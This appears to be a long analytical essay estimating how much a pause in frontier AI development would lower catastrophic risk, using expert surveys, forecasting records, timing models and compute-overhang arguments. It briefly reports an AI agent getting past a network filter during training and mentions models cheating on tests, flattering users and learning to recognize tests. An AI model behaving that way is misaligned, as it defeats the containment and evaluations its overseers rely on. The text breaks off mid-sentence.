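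A lower threshold for catastrophe can also produce alarming numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The separate figures do not give the chance of at least one such catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are related. At exactly 10 percent for each of the 18 risks, that chance would be 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if one event would trigger them all.

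Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey, and about one in ten responded. It thinks people at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to compile its list. When organizers asked nearly the same question at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average answer was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. Samotsvety's write-up gives little weight to surveys of AI experts because most of these experts don't regard forecasting the effects of very powerful AI as part of their job.

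Some respondents prefer not to give a number, and a median leaves them out. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported on a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematicians put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group said that too little is known to estimate it.

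Asking more forecasters helps only if they think independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models probably agree so closely because they share training data, which includes much of the public debate and may include the surveys themselves. Opinions about policy don't supply a probability either. In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person could reasonably favor that at a risk of 1 percent or 50 percent, depending on whose lives count.

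### When dangerous AI might arrive

The value of a pause also depends on when the dangerous models would otherwise arrive, since safety research on much earlier models may not apply to them.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and that the median date if this happens is 2050. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40 percent chance by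 2050, and the overall chance would not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project's members expect the Automated Coder to arrive between 2027 and 2030. If the takeoff then lasts 18 months, AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks would follow between about 2028 and 2032. This requires more skill than the panel's definition of AGI, though the panel also requires an affordable product on the market. Those requirements might explain a few years of the difference but not two decades, and the median expert's figures imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The two groups' dates plainly conflict, unlike their risk estimates.

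Researchers' dates also depend heavily on wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. In the 2023 survey the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An estimator's choice of question therefore determines whether the median researcher appears to expect such AI within a couple of decades or near the end of the century.

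### What forecasters' records show

When experts disagree this much, it is natural to ask who has been right before. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on ordinary forecasting questions. The median expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki. Months of organized debate hardly narrowed the gap.

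By 2025, the Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four of them, which concerned AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened. These figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
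| Its score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some of their technology forecasts were too high. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

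Forecasters continued to make errors about AI. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hardest problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially. The 33 percent result is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a comment on the post notes that the model solved five problems out of 15. But something similar happened in spring 2026 with the length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The panel expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

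The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. With only 38 questions, this doesn't prove that skill at forecasting near-term events is unrelated to skill at forecasting long-term risks, but it gives an estimator no reason to favor the experts' 3 percent over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse.

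Benchmark forecasts also test only one of the conditions for a catastrophe, which is that AI becomes capable enough. The AI must also pursue harmful goals or serve people who do, safeguards must fail, and nobody must be able to repair the damage. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's risks of 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. Her overall risk is 3.6 percent. If she learns that she has been underestimating AI and raises the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, her risk rises to 6.8 percent. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, it would be only 10 percent. To get near the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, she would also have to change her mind about whether people can control such systems (or count takeovers that kill few people), and scores in mathematics and programming provide little evidence about control.

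Testing the risk forecasts by waiting to see whether they come true is slow. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent, ten years without a catastrophe favor the first by only 2.6 to one. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give the first a 72 percent chance of being right. And if the second forecaster thinks the danger begins only with the takeoff, years without a catastrophe before then are no evidence against her forecast.

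Better forecasting tools have not removed the difficulty. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on short-range questions, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that the best forecasters, human and artificial, have kept underestimating AI. It lists among their failures a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year. These misses may all be a single mistake, because AI's abilities tend to improve together. If so, a long list of them is weaker evidence of bias than it appears.

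### Why risk given a pause is not the effect of a pause

An estimator could skip the general forecasts and ask directly how likely catastrophe is with a pause and without one. A decision market does this with bets. Traders bet on the outcome under each policy, and in theory the government can judge from the prices which policy is better. The organizers refund the bets on the policy that isn't adopted.

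The trouble is that pauses don't happen at random. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from elections. A forecaster may expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, because a bad economy is what makes the opposition win. In the same way, governments are more likely to halt AI development when they have reason to be frightened. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world:

| | Calm world | Alarming world |
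|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 5% | 40% |
| Risk with a pause | 4% | 32% |
| Chance that a pause happens | 10% | 60% |

The pause cuts the risk by a fifth in both worlds. A pause happens in 35 percent of all cases, 5 percent calm and 30 percent alarming. No pause happens in the other 65 percent, 45 calm and 20 alarming. So a perfectly accurate forecaster would report:

Risk given a pause: (0.05 × 4% + 0.30 × 32%) / 0.35 = 28%

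Risk given no pause: (0.45 × 5% + 0.20 × 40%) / 0.65 ≈ 16%

A government that compared these two numbers would reject a policy that helps in every world. The pause looks dangerous because 86 percent of the worlds with a pause are alarming ones, against 31 percent of those without. The risk would be 18 percent if the government paused in every world and 22.5 percent if it never paused, so pausing actually lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, while the forecasts show an increase of 12.

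Forecasters could solve the problem by asking about each kind of world separately, if they could tell which kind they were in. Usually they would have only a rough sign, such as a serious AI incident. Suppose such an incident happens in 80 percent of alarming worlds and 20 percent of calm ones, and governments respond to the real danger as before. Comparing pausing with not pausing separately in worlds with and without an incident, then averaging the results, gives a risk of 26 percent with a pause and 18 percent without, so the pause still looks harmful.

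The bias can also run in the other direction. Countries able to agree on a pause may be competent in other ways that make AI safer. Conditional forecasts would then overstate the pause's benefit by including the effects of that competence. Someone who doesn't know why pauses happen can't tell which way to correct the forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could work through many more combinations of circumstances than people can. Ten yes-or-no variables, for example, make 1,024 combinations. But nobody has shown that this works, and when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is now testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what it causes. This is a good test of the method, although the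 real decision about AI happens only once. Decision markets have another problem because winning a bet on extinction is worth nothing. Traders would have to bet on a substitute, such as the number of serious incidents over the next year, which they could forecast perfectly without knowing much about extinction.

The same caution applies to the panel's figures of 2 percent with slow AI progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Slowing AI down would not necessarily remove 8 points of risk. Progress might be slow because the technology reaches a natural limit, whereas halting a technology that could advance quickly leaves that potential in place. The panelists did give a causal reason for part of the difference, which is that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. The Institute claims only to have partly identified the added risk. The AI Futures Project's comparison of full speed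 with risk ceilings is the right kind of comparison because it describes what a policy would do to the same world, but its numbers are assumed.

### What earlier pauses measured

Past research pauses might show what a pause does. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case the resulting bacteria spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter laboratory precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with doing much to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks.

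Scientists later measured some of the danger. In experiments in the late 1970s, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did, and the US government gradually relaxed its rules. The experiments did not measure how many accidents the moratorium prevented, which may be none if the work was as safe as it later seemed. The episode is good evidence that a small scientific community can pause for seven months, but much weaker evidence about whether AI companies can, because they face pressure from customers and investors.

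In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government suspended new funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 and introduced a new review process. During the suspension, it commissioned a detailed analysis of risks and benefits. The analysis had to model many accident rates because laboratories had published little about how often their staff made mistakes.

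Nobody knows how many accidents the pause prevented. Suppose ten laboratories stopped for three years, and each would otherwise have had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus. Even without the pause, there would have been a 97 percent chance of no release, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the pause prevented an accident. The pause also covered only US federal funding, and the absence of an accident in the United States would not show whether similar work had moved abroad.

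The 2026 pauses at AI companies are closer to the case in question, but they were short and partial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, said the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, for two weeks that summer. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, and the company announced a broader pause.

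The public knows roughly what the companies stopped and for how long, but not how much the risk changed. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, but that may not mean the first pause achieved little, because closer monitoring after the summer's incidents would have found more misbehavior even if there was less of it. A company could learn more from its next pause by counting unauthorized actions per thousand agent runs, with the same monitoring before and after. That would still measure only its present models' behavior, while most of the danger that a pause is supposed to reduce comes from models it has not yet built.

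## Estimating how much safety the extra time buys

A pause lowers the risk from AI only if people use the extra time to make later models safer. Estimating ΔP, the fall in risk from a pause, therefore requires an estimate of safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of models that nobody has built yet. If safety productivity is high, a short pause could remove most of the risk, but if it is zero, a pause only adds months in which something else can go wrong.

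### The rule for waiting

Suppose developers could launch superintelligence in any year they chose. While they wait, something other than AI might end civilization, with a hazard of m a year. The launch itself causes a catastrophe with probability P, which falls as safety research advances. The chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

W = e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Each further year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion m. It raises the second by the fall in P divided by (1 − P). So waiting pays while

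(fall in P per year) / (1 − P) > m

If P falls at a steady proportional rate r, the yearly fall is rP, and the rule becomes

wait while P > m / (m + r)

Damon Binder set out this rule in 2021, in what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. For example, if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work cuts AI risk by 10 percent a year, developers should wait until AI risk falls to just under 1 percent.

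The rule compares the background hazard with the proportional rise in the chance of success. Cutting a 1 percent risk by 10 percent raises that chance by only 0.1 of a percentage point, so with a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the launch should go ahead. It is easy to misread the rule and compare the hazard with the 10 percent fall in AI risk instead, which would wrongly favor delay.

Bostrom's 2026 version counts only people alive today, so the background hazard is their death rate of one in forty a year, m0, which a successful launch lowers to one in 1,400, m1. People also gain the years they live while they wait, which slightly reduces the cost of waiting. Differentiating their expected remaining years of life with respect to the launch date gives

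wait while P > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It determines how long the wait lasts, but the risk at which waiting should stop depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety progress. The table adds that stopping point to a selection of the optimal delays that Bostrom calculated:

| Fall in AI risk per year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
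|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's table prints 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. His formula gives 31.4, so the printed figure is probably a copying error.)

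Safety progress that is either very slow or very fast favors an early launch. If risk starts at 50 percent and falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, the deaths that occur during a delay outweigh the added safety, so waiting is pointless. If risk falls by 90 percent a year, the safety work is nearly finished in under two years. The longest worthwhile wait from a 50 percent starting risk is 9.6 years, when risk falls by about 7.5 percent a year. Someone who becomes more optimistic about safety research may therefore want a longer or shorter pause, depending on how fast they previously expected risk to fall.

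The length of the best wait is also a poor guide to how much the wait is worth. In this model, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk gives people an average of 700 more years of life. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, the 9.4-year wait raises the average to about 910. If risk falls by 99 percent a year, a one-year wait raises it to about 1,360.

The death rate of one in forty makes these waits too short. At the actual rate of about 0.8 percent a year, someone who expects risk to fall by 10 percent a year should wait until it falls to about 6 percent rather than 19 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the wait would last about 11 years instead of eight months.

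### How Gan's model turns research into safety

Bostrom leaves the rate of progress as a free input, and the table shows the result for each rate but not which rate is right. Gan tries to derive a rate from existing judgments about AI risk. Gan's model covers the takeoff period that begins with the Automated Coder.

Safety research in this model builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. The same factor applies to the state hazard of models in use and to the step hazard of advancing to stronger ones. At the usual effort, which Gan sets at 5 percent of a company's compute, S grows by 0.086 a month. Since e^(−0.086) is about 0.917, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve months remove 64 percent, which puts Gan's value between the 50 and 90 percent rows of Bostrom's table.

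Gan derived the 8.3 percent from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. In the example, risk ceilings cut the risk of takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. To get a monthly rate from those two numbers, Gan treats the ceilings as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute stays constant. After the pause, development follows the same path as before. Gan then solves for the productivity that gives a risk of 40 percent. Gan calls treating the ceilings as a pause a modeling assumption.

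This is a large assumption, because the project also expects the ceilings to push companies toward safer methods, which a plain pause would not do. If some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from those methods, Gan overstates how much safety the research produced. The result also depends on the project's guess of 40 percent. With the same method, a guess of 60 percent would have given 3.6 percent a month, and a guess of 20 percent would have given 14.5 percent.

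### The same pause at other productivities

Gan's equation for the pause can show how much depends on this one number. If k is the monthly growth of S, the cumulative hazard with a 12-month pause is

H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12k)) / k + 1.386 × e^(−12k)

The first term is the hazard from running existing models during the pause. It starts at 0.00235 a month and shrinks as knowledge builds up. The second is the hazard from the takeoff that follows. Without a pause it would be 1.386, or a 75 percent risk, and the pause multiplies it by e^(−12k). At Gan's value of k, the two terms are 0.018 and 0.493, for a total of 0.511, or a 40 percent risk.

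The table below repeats the calculation at other productivities. Apart from the fitted case, these figures are new arithmetic from Gan's equations and do not appear in the paper. There are two ways to do it. One keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent whatever the productivity. The other keeps the underlying danger of the models fixed, so that the full-speed risk changes too:

| Safety productivity | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after the pause, if full speed always means 75% | Risk without the pause, if the models' danger is fixed | Risk after the pause, if the models' danger is fixed |
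|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the fitted value | 15.8% | 17% | 32% | 6% |
| Fitted value | 8.3% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Half | 4.2% | 57% | 94% | 81% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 67% | 98% | 95% |
| Zero | 0% | 76% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

If the risk at full speed is held at 75 percent, the same pause lowers risk by 35 percentage points at the fitted productivity, 58 at double that value, and 18 at half. At zero productivity, it raises risk by almost a point, because the existing models stay in use for another year and nobody learns anything. If rivals respond to the pause by adding 30 points of risk, it is still worthwhile at the fitted productivity but not at half that value.

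Holding the danger of the models constant changes the result, because companies do safety research even if there is no pause. If that research is twice as productive, the ordinary work done during an 18-month takeoff already removes much of the danger, and the benefit of the pause falls from 35 points to 26. If it is half as productive, the benefit falls to 13, because a year of weak research hardly helps against such dangerous models. More productive safety research can therefore weaken the case for a pause, just as it can shorten the best wait in Bostrom's model.

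The right calculation depends on what the estimator knows. Someone who trusts the 75 percent as a forecast should hold it fixed. But if the estimator starts from a view of how dangerous the models would be without any safety work, lower productivity must raise the full-speed risk. Combining a 75 percent full-speed risk with the higher danger of the other calculation would count the weakness of safety research twice.

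The sign of the effect is much more secure than its size. With the full-speed risk at 75 percent, a pause at the start of the takeoff lowers AI risk if each month of research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard, which is a fiftieth of Gan's value. The bar is so low because the model assumes that the AI in use at that point is still fairly safe, so a year of waiting costs little. If that AI were ten times as dangerous to keep running, research would have to be ten times as productive to justify the wait. (Gan also finds that pauses late in the takeoff can raise the risk, since the models in use by then are much more dangerous.)

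An estimator who is unsure about productivity should average the risks, not the productivities. Suppose research is equally likely to have double the fitted productivity or none. The average productivity is then the fitted value, which gives a risk of 40 percent after the pause. But the risk is 17 percent if productivity is double and 76 percent if it is zero, for an average of about 46 percent. Using the average productivity therefore overstates the benefit of the pause by 6 percentage points. This happens because the first units of safety knowledge remove the most risk, so lower productivity than expected raises the risk more than equally higher productivity reduces it.

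### What makes a month of research productive

The fitted value assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute. A pause frees the compute that companies normally use for capabilities research, and they could give it to safety. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since companies also learn by studying models in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the share is s, learning compared with the usual rate is

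0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Giving safety research all of a company's compute multiplies its share by 20 but its speed of learning by only 2.74. These diminishing returns are assumed, not estimated. They are plausible because extra chips do not supply new ideas or experienced researchers. Even so, the use of the freed compute matters a great deal in Gan's scenario. With the same 12-month pause and the full-speed risk fixed at 75 percent:

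| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Risk after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 0.5 | 57% |
| 5% for safety, as usual | 1 | 40% |
| 55% for safety, including all the freed research compute | 2.16 | 15% |
| All for safety | 2.74 | 9% |

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a strict halt by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. This would be the least productive of these uses. It is easier to police than a rule that allows safety research, but on these assumptions it leaves nearly four times as much risk as moving the freed compute to safety. If companies learned nothing from models in use, it would not lower the risk at all. The more productive uses would divert compute to safety research, so customers would lose some or all of their service.

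Productivity also depends on which models researchers can study. Amodei objected to the 2023 calls for a pause on these grounds. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because nobody yet knows what its design will be. Once it exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress as researchers test the system and try safeguards on it. He then expects about a year of less rapid but still fast progress, followed by several years at roughly the initial moderate pace. After that, only slow, fundamental work would remain.

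If Bostrom is right, no single monthly rate can describe the value of extra time. A month just after the system becomes available could be worth many times as much as a month today, and a fifth year of waiting could be worth very little. Applying the rate of progress during the burst to a ten-year pause would greatly overestimate what the pause would achieve. Bostrom's sequence is a reasoned guess, and the burst could be smaller than he expects if the system behaves well under study and differently in use.

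In Gan's main scenario, research on the Automated Coder protects against all later models equally well. In an alternative version, half of that knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, then lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. That is still a large benefit, but it depends on the same fitted productivity, so uncertainty about how much knowledge stays useful adds to the uncertainty about productivity. A method for detecting lies in one model might fail on a successor that reasons differently, while a method for training honesty might carry over well. Anyone estimating the benefit of a pause therefore needs a view on which kind of research it would mostly produce.

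AI could also speed up the research. Amodei thinks safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but "not a number a regulator can rely on." If AI assistance had the same effect as ten times the safety compute, Gan's formula would roughly double the speed of learning. The gain could be greater if AI supplied ideas as well as labor, or smaller if people had to check most of its work. During a pause, the assistants would stop improving, so researchers would spend all of the extra time working with the models available when the pause began.

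### Why test results do not give a hazard rate

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. Laboratories can measure how well the research fixes particular faults, but turning those results into a value for S requires further assumptions. Suppose a team of AI researchers works on ten known failures of a model, such as cheating on programming tests or flattering its users, and eliminates eight of them in a month. If the ten failures made up the whole hazard and contributed equally, the month's work would have removed 80 percent of it, as much as about 19 months of research at Gan's fitted rate. If the eight fixed failures accounted for only a tenth of the hazard, the month's work would have removed as much as about five weeks of research at that rate.

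The experiment would not distinguish these cases. Researchers test for failures they can define and detect, but a catastrophe might come from one nobody had listed. The easiest failures to fix may also be the least dangerous. Training a model to pass a test can also teach it to recognize the test, in which case the measured failures disappear but the hazard does not fall.

How quickly AI systems fix a given list of failures is better evidence of how much they speed up research than of how much safety the research produces. If they fixed the failures in a tenth of the time people needed, an estimator could reasonably assume higher productivity for that kind of work. But if people must still decide which failures matter, and that takes half their time, even instant fixes would only double the speed of the whole process.

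A more useful experiment would be to develop safety methods on one generation of models, apply them unchanged to the next, and look for failures that the methods' developers had not seen. This would show how much of the knowledge carries over, which a test on a single model cannot do. Researchers would still have to infer the risk of irreversible loss of control from ordinary failures, because they can't observe such a loss in advance.

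Extra time also gives developers information about whether a system is safe, which has some value even if the system itself does not improve. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system each time safety work has cut its risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 95 percent risk fails 19 times in 20, so a few tests would expose it. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so someone who thought the two risks equally likely would give the lower one only a 53 percent chance after a pass. Such tests could stop a disastrous launch, but they could not show that a company was meeting a limit of 1 percent a month.

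### Risks that continue during a delay

Gan's calculation counts only the danger from AI. Other dangers continue during a pause, and superintelligence might have reduced some of them. McAleese's *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* (2022) gives future advances in synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as the main examples. McAleese argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low.

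The waiting rule compares how much AI risk falls in a year with the chance that something else ends civilization in that year. Comparing the total sizes of the risks is a reasonable first check, but it can mislead. If AI risk is 50 percent and nothing researchers do will lower it, waiting only adds other dangers, however small they are. If AI risk is 2 percent and a year of research would halve it, waiting a year lowers AI risk by one percentage point, which is worthwhile even if the other risks total 10 percent over the century.

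The comparison should include only dangers that superintelligence would remove. If an asteroid or a pandemic would be just as likely to end civilization after a successful launch, that risk is no reason to launch sooner. The estimator should therefore use the difference between the hazard before and after the launch, as Bostrom does with death rates.

For long delays, the optimal wait depends heavily on the background hazard. Suppose AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the only goal is human survival. Binder's rule then gives an optimal wait of about 59 years if the background hazard is 0.01 percent a year, 38 years if it is 0.1 percent and 17 years if it is 1 percent. Few people have much evidence for choosing one of these hazards over the other two.

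The hazard might also change during the delay. Bostrom warns that AI just short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. If these dangers doubled his assumed death rate, the best wait, starting from a 50 percent risk, would fall from 9.4 years to about 4.3. McAleese suggests that enhancing human intelligence could make AI itself less risky, which would favor a longer delay if the enhancement arrived in time.

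The value of a one-year pause depends much less on these other risks. If productivity is a quarter of Gan's fitted value and the full-speed risk is 75 percent, the pause raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 25 to about 33 percent. A background hazard of 1 percent a year, which is high for human extinction, would reduce that gain by only about a third of a percentage point.

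## Choosing when to pause and allowing for faster progress afterwards

The earlier estimates that a year's pause could cut the risk to 40 or 15 percent assume that companies afterwards develop AI no faster than they would have without the pause. They could probably go faster, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas during a pause, and companies can use both when it ends. This stock of unused compute and ideas, known as an overhang, can make a pause much less valuable, and it affects when a pause should start.

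### How an overhang builds up

In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months even when it isn't allowed to train new models, so a company that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research then goes twice as fast. The takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, and its final milestone arrives only 5.2 months late. The company is never ahead of where it would have been without the pause, but it passes through each remaining stage more quickly. Ideas that researchers save up during the pause could shorten the takeoff further.

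*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this argument against the pauses then under discussion, most of which covered software but not chips. From 2006 to 2021, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve so abruptly that developers would have little time to find and fix one model's faults before the next arrived. Lifting it gradually would help, but according to the essay, governments would probably not do this well. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett's contribution to the same debate, warned that capabilities could jump almost overnight when a pause ended, with a larger jump after a longer pause.

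The 16-fold figure is for a ten-year pause. At the same rate, computing would become only about 15 percent cheaper during a six-month pause, the length proposed in the best-known open letter of 2023. Most of the overhang after a short pause would come from companies buying more chips, so its size depends on whether investors keep paying for data centers.

One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that pausing and then removing every limit makes a sudden takeoff more likely, but denied that anyone was proposing this. The jump could also be smaller if companies don't immediately know how to use four times as many chips in a single training run. And AI that speeds up its own development could produce a fast takeoff even without a pause, in which case the pause would be responsible for only part of the speed.

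The effect of a pause also depends on what it covers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the overhang into unspent investment, more efficient hardware and more efficient software. If takeoff is near, pausing only software work can greatly raise the takeoff's maximum speed, because companies can run more AI researchers when it begins. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and supports the ability to restrain AI development, adds that a sudden release of stored-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it. Gan's hazard excludes that harm because it covers only loss of control.

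### When catching up lowers the risk

Faster progress after a pause is not always more dangerous. Gan considers the extreme case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, if compute stays fixed, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff only raises the risk, as before, adding 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard.

If compute grows, the company spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels of capability. This removes 0.201 of state hazard, seven times what the pause added. Total risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything. The step hazard doesn't change, because Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed.

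A later start makes the pause itself more dangerous, because stronger models stay in use while the company waits. The two effects cancel out if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a pause that starts any later raises the risk. Under Gan's equations, a 12-month pause that starts at about month 15, halfway up the capability scale, raises the risk from 75 to about 83 percent.

When safety research does work, catching up has a cost that this case leaves out. A company that finishes the takeoff in 11 months instead of 18 does nearly seven fewer months of safety research on the way. The effect is large enough to change the results for a year's pause at the start of the takeoff. The last column below is new arithmetic from Gan's equations, at the fitted productivity of safety research:

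| Use of compute during the pause | Risk if the original pace resumes | Risk if the company uses its extra compute to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 57% | 70% |
| 5% for safety, as usual | 40% | 52% |
| 55% for safety, including all the freed research compute | 15% | 20% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent. A halt that sends all compute to customers therefore loses about three-quarters of its benefit if companies may catch up afterwards. Limiting the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research after the pause could prevent this. With four times the compute, a company needs to use only an eighth of it, instead of half, to repeat its original pace. The government would have to enforce that limit for the whole takeoff, when companies would have strong reasons to want it lifted.

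### When hazard rises faster than speed

Gan's result for useless research depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines what happens if it is not. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases the risk from new technology if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

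A simplified version shows why. Suppose a developer makes one unit of progress at speed v. The hazard along the way is

s/v + c × v^(p − 1)

The first term is state hazard, which accumulates at s per month for 1/v months. The second is step hazard. Its size is set by c, and p determines how steeply it rises each month with speed. If p is 1, as Gan assumes, the second term doesn't depend on speed, so going faster only reduces the time exposed to state hazard. If p is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard and doubles the step hazard per unit of progress.

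In Gan's scenario with useless research, the year's pause at the start breaks even when p is about 1.6, leaving total risk unchanged at 75 percent. At that value, doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly step hazard. If p is 2, the pause raises total risk to about 78 percent. Nobody has developed the same models twice at different speeds, so there is no direct evidence about p. It could well be above 1 if haste leads companies to skip tests, or if staff can check only a limited number of changes a month.

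When p is above 1, a steady pace creates less step hazard than a halt followed by a sprint. Suppose developers must take four steps in 24 months. If they stop for the first year and take all four steps in the second, they move at twice the steady speed for half the time, and with p at 2 their total step hazard doubles. The sprint may still shorten the time spent with the most dangerous models, so the better choice depends on how much of the danger is state hazard.

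Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and may be high, because some dangerous technologies already exist and progress can make them safer. But they are writing about technology in general, and consider a "sector-neutral acceleration" in which protective technologies advance along with dangerous ones. A pause confined to frontier AI would let vaccines and computer security continue to improve, so their argument against stagnation is weaker for such a pause.

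### What a month is worth at each stage

Suppose that companies do return to their original pace after a pause. Gan then has a simple test for a short pause at any point. One more month of waiting lowers the risk if

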